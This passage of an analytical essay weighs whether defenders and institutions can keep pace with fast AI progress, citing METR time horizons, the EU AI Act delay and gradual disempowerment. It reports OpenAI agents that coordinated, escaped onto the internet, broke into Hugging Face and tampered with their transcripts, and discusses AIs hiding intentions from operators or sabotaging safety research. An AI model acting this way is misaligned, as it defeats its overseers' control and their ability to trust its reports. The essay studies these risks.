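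The main duties have been postponed by sixteen months. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by a factor of 2^(16/3.6), or about 22, in that time. The table applies the same formula to two other delays and to METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time.

| Delay | Length | Rise in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Rise in time horizon, doubling every 7 months |
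|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patch for a flaw under attack | 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Postponement of the EU's main high-risk duties | 16 months | 22 times | 4.9 times |
| Approval of a new health technology, by Kurzweil's lower figure | 5 years | About 100,000 times | 380 times |

Nobody has good grounds for extending either trend for five years, so the last row mainly shows that medical approval is far too slow for a technology that improves this fast. Defenders do much better with the three-month lag in the first row, which leaves them facing models less than twice as capable, by this measure, as when they started.

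A 22-fold rise in time horizon does not mean that danger also rose 22-fold. METR's tasks have clear goals, and a model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. In a real attack, the first failed step may alert the defenders. The harm also depends on who has access to the model, what they want, and how much the same model helps defenders. These factors could make danger rise more slowly than the horizon, but it could also rise faster, because a model that can work unaided for a week might carry out an attack that a model limited to a day's work cannot.

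The postponement removes little protection against superintelligence, since the high-risk duties mostly concern ordinary uses such as hiring and credit. The Act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 as planned. The delay is better evidence about legislators, who still needed more time despite having a law, a date and two years' notice.

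Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency plans in advance for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including a loss of control, and activate them when the evidence calls for it. They also suggest using AI to speed up government work, if officials can do so safely. Having a plan ready could cut the lag from years to weeks. But officials would have to guess what future AI will be able to do, much as Kurzweil's defenders would have had to design a nanotechnology immune system before anyone had built a nanobot.

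### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

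This is the best outside assessment of how far a leading company's defenses had kept up, and it is not encouraging. Safeguards can improve along with the models, but the models' limited ability protects people only until more capable ones arrive. If time horizons rise another 22-fold, anyone who wants to call the risk low will probably need a reason other than limited ability.

Models with limited ability can already cause serious trouble. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to complete hacking tests separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026, and independent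 investigators published a report in August. People had time to find out what happened and respond, as gradual co-evolution requires, partly because the agents were not capable enough to stop them.

### How to tell whether the response is catching up

The first evidence of whether defenders are keeping pace should come from software security, because so many people record what happens there. It would be encouraging if maintainers fixed confirmed flaws faster than AI found new ones, and if the typical time to patch a flaw under attack fell from three months to a few days. The number of flaws found is a poor guide, since a rise could mean that defenders are looking harder. The clearest sign of falling behind would be a growing number of successful attacks on organizations that had done everything the NCSC recommends. Defenders would then need new protections, not just more diligence in using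 the old ones.

A useful test of merger would compare a healthy person using an implant with an equally skilled person using the same AI through a keyboard and screen. If the implant user's work was no better or faster, there would be no reason to think the implant helped people keep up. A large and growing advantage for the implant user would be the first good evidence for Kurzweil's plan.

The pace of institutions is harder to measure, but a second postponement of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems would be a bad sign, particularly if time horizons were doubling even faster by then. It would be a good sign if governments could act on a new danger within a few months, using powers they had set up beforehand.

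For AI itself, the best evidence would be an outside review finding that a model capable of great harm posed little risk because its safeguards worked. The review would also have to come soon enough to matter. METR published its assessment about three months after the date it covered, nearly long enough for the time horizon to double. If reviews take longer while companies replace their models sooner, reviewers will mostly be assessing models that have already been replaced.

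## Whether slow growth would have been enough

If machines could do the defending, people would not need to keep pace with AI themselves, and the defense-first reply might hold even in a fast takeoff. It might also fail in a slow one, because extra time helps only if people can find a way to control something more intelligent than they are.

### Defenses that run at machine speed

Some defenses already work without waiting for a person to act, such as mail filters that can block malicious attachments before the recipient sees them. If AI could also find, repair and test flaws in software and install the fixes, the response lag would shrink as the threat sped up, and defenders would fall no further behind. This is the best argument that defenders need only a favorable balance between attack and defense, not a slow takeoff.

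Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that people can improve this balance by speeding up particular uses of AI, so that protective abilities arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. Their examples include forecasting tools, automated treaty verification, systems that stop people from making pandemic viruses, and AI that does safety research. They write that if AI could do that research early enough, a seemingly impossible task might become "just an issue of devoting enough compute to it."

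Developers could prepare by collecting training data for protective tasks, writing tests that models can practice on, reserving computing power, and making sure the eventual users are ready to adopt the tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build the most profitable tools promptly anyway. Extra effort might therefore bring those forward by only a few weeks or months, but it might bring less profitable tools forward by years.

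Even a small head start is valuable when AI is improving quickly. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a defense that arrives six months early faces AI about a third as capable as the AI it would otherwise face.

This plan is more selective than More's advice that open societies speed up, which would make the threats arrive sooner too. It is also largely a local strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, since one group can carry it out alone.

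But dangerous work may speed up more than protective work. Ord expects this if AI takes over AI research, because safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's understanding would probably lag behind. He adds that even without an intelligence explosion, a tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

A made-up example shows how defenders could lose ground even with the same tools. Suppose AI does 99 percent of the work of improving AI and 80 percent of the work of building a defense, all of it a hundred times as fast as people did. People do the rest at their old speed. A defense that used to take 24 months now takes five. But AI progress is fifty times as fast, so in those five months AI advances as far as it once would have in 21 years. That is about ten times as far as AI used to advance while a defense was being built, even though the defenders now work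 almost five times as fast.

To avoid this, defenders would also have to hand over the slow human part of their work, including deciding what to install and when to act.

### The defender needs an AI it can trust

People can safely hand those decisions to an AI only if it is trustworthy, meaning that it reliably does what they intend and does not mislead them, even when it is more capable than they are. An AI that protects a power grid, for example, needs permission to change the grid's software. If it has aims of its own, the defenders have given it the access an attacker would want.

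Some protective work needs much less trust, because people can check the result without relying on whoever produced it. They can run an old attack against a repaired program, or use simple software to check each step of a mathematical proof. An untrustworthy AI could be very useful for work like this. But safety researchers most need to know whether an AI will still behave well once it is far more capable, and nobody has an equally simple check for that.

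Automated safety research could therefore go very well or very badly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, describes both outcomes. If the AIs are trustworthy enough to make real progress, each generation can help make the next one more trustworthy. If they aren't, they may contribute little, or sabotage the research while pretending to help. Ord warns that one untrustworthy AI could corrupt every AI built after it.

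Defense does not strictly require a slow takeoff. A trustworthy AI could run defenses at machine speed if developers built it before progress became too fast for people to check, and if it stayed nearly as capable as the most advanced systems. Kurzweil needed the time a slow takeoff would provide because he had no method for building such an AI.

### Time without a method

Kurzweil made an exception of strong AI because, he argued, a greater intelligence always gets around a lesser one's measures. That reason doesn't depend on speed. If he was right, a superintelligence that took fifty years to arrive would escape human controls just as surely as one that took a week. Slow growth could help people merge with the machines or teach them good values, but it would not make the controls stronger.

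A slow takeoff lets people make mistakes with weaker AI and correct them. This is a large benefit if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones and the corrections still work later.

Yudkowsky doubted that slow growth would be enough. In comments published with his conversation with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he imagined an AI that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to catch it. A slightly better AI that could hide everything would do what the first one avoided. The AI's behavior would therefore change suddenly even though its ability to hide improved gradually. Until then, the operators might be pleased that their AI had learned to avoid things they disliked.

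This story assumes that the AI becomes good at hiding before it makes a revealing mistake. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face made the mistake first, and a slow takeoff should produce more such incidents for people to learn from. But if incidents later became rare, people would have trouble telling whether the AIs had become safer or just better at hiding.

### How fast a "slow" takeoff can be

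Yudkowsky was responding to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slow takeoff was more likely because a slightly worse version of any invention is easier to build. Someone would therefore build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly powerful one, and that earlier AI would already transform the economy and warfare.

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* quotes his further prediction that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

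At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Successive doublings that took eight, four, two and one years would fit Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. They would take 15 years in total, but the last two would take only three.

Legislatures would struggle with this schedule. The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems are now due to begin six years and eight months after the European Commission proposed the law. If legislators proposed a similar law at the start of the four-year doubling, its duties would begin during the one-year doubling, when the economy was more than six times as large.

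Growth figures might not give them much warning either. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, describes an AI sector that grows smoothly but has little effect on total output until it is about to transform the economy. Suppose, for example, that AI starts as a thousandth of the economy and doubles every six months, while everything else grows 3 percent a year.

| Year | Growth of the whole economy |
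|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 6 | 142% |

Although AI grows at a constant rate, this isn't a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because total output rises by only about two-thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Officials who waited to see unusual growth would have perhaps two years to act.

Yudkowsky expected even less warning. He thought world output would stay on trend until AI suddenly ended the world, because regulation and slow adoption would limit the economic effect of earlier systems. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but approving and distributing it would take as long as before. The obstacles More called shock absorbers would then keep economic growth normal while AI became dangerous.

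Christiano thought that very powerful AI would arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and people were probably alarmed. Yudkowsky answered that alarm doesn't guarantee a sensible response. Covid had come in fairly predictable waves, he wrote, yet rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. Covid is a mixed example, though. People began receiving vaccines within about a year, much sooner than usual, so governments can evidently act fast on part of a problem while neglecting the rest.

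### Losing influence by consent

Even a slow takeoff with obedient AI could leave people powerless. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI trying to take it from them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from two reasons why economies and governments serve people. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and economies and governments need people to function. Wages make up about 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes already have less reason to listen to their citizens.

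If AI did most of the work, this dependence would disappear. A company that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to one that let AI decide. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, and AI could help it predict and prevent protests. Companies made rich by AI could lobby for rules that let them replace still more people.

This argument uses Kurzweil's market test, in which customers must accept each small step, against him. Suppose a business lets AI choose its suppliers. The business saves money and its customers pay less, so both have a reason to accept the change. Each such decision slightly reduces people's influence over the economy, but that gives no single buyer much reason to refuse. The steps also weaken the test, because most customers earn their money by working and would have less to spend if AI took their jobs.

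A slower takeoff might even make these steps easier to accept, since nobody would face a change large enough to refuse.

People could start losing influence while they still had their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If working with AI shifts a team's output away from human values, but the team still outperforms people working alone, important work may increasingly fail to reflect what people want. These teams are also the closest most people in 2026 come to merging with machines, so merging doesn't guarantee that human values will prevail.

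Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this could happen even if every AI followed its instructions. They propose measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight of critical choices, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries that adopted them might fall behind. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" to stop the process. A supportive response, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, offers no good solution either.

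### Would everyone lose influence?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes how far gradual disempowerment could go if AI were trustworthy. If AI did all the work, the income would go to AI's owners. AI could invest their money, and governments could tax any wages that AIs earned. Owners would still decide what culture to pay for. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them before they lost control. Most people might lose their influence, but a small elite would keep its own. The notes put the chance that everyone loses influence despite trustworthy AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

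This is a good objection to the claim that every human would lose influence. It does little to help the defense-first case, because More and Kurzweil did not set out to protect only the owners of AI companies. Wealth may not secure power for long, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position. If people relied on government payments instead, they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work. Hanson's plan for people to live as property owners has a similar weakness, because it depends on someone continuing to enforce their rights.

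The notes also suggest leaving much of the problem until later, because a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and they could use powerful AI to help them respond. This is close to the gradual adaptation that Kurzweil and his allies imagined, except that it explicitly requires AI that won't sabotage the effort. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by the time people understood the danger, they would have lost much of their power to respond. Waiting is safe only if the understanding comes first, and measuring people's influence now would help to find out whether it will.

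Near the end, the notes describe a version of the danger that their author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world, and the market favors less trustworthy products because customers increasingly choose AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority.

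Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these gradual scenarios leave out organized opposition. He argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. Customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity," before the AI arrives. Trends that look steady could then branch or reverse.

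Like Brown and Duguid, Jedlička is right that people won't necessarily accept losing power. But he doesn't show that their resistance would succeed, and the conflict he expects could push governments to build military AI faster. A slow takeoff would at least give people time to organize while employers and governments still needed them.

### Fast or slow, with or without trustworthy AI

The table shows what the defense-first answer can achieve, depending on the speed of takeoff and on whether developers know how to make AI trustworthy. A slow takeoff makes them more likely to learn how, because they can study systems closer to the ones they will eventually have to control. But they could also spend the extra time making AI more capable.

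| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers can make AI trustworthy** | People can test each system, correct mistakes and build defenses with AI's help. They may still give up their influence step by step, or lose it to the few who own the AI. | AI can defend people at machine speed if developers make it trustworthy before the takeoff and it stays close to the most capable systems. People have little chance to correct a mistake. |
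| **Developers cannot make AI trustworthy** | Defenses work against weaker AI and many human attackers. People have time to look for a solution or agree to stop, but their protection fails once AI can get around it. | People have almost no protection against the AI itself. Defenses against germs or hackers help only while people remain in control. |
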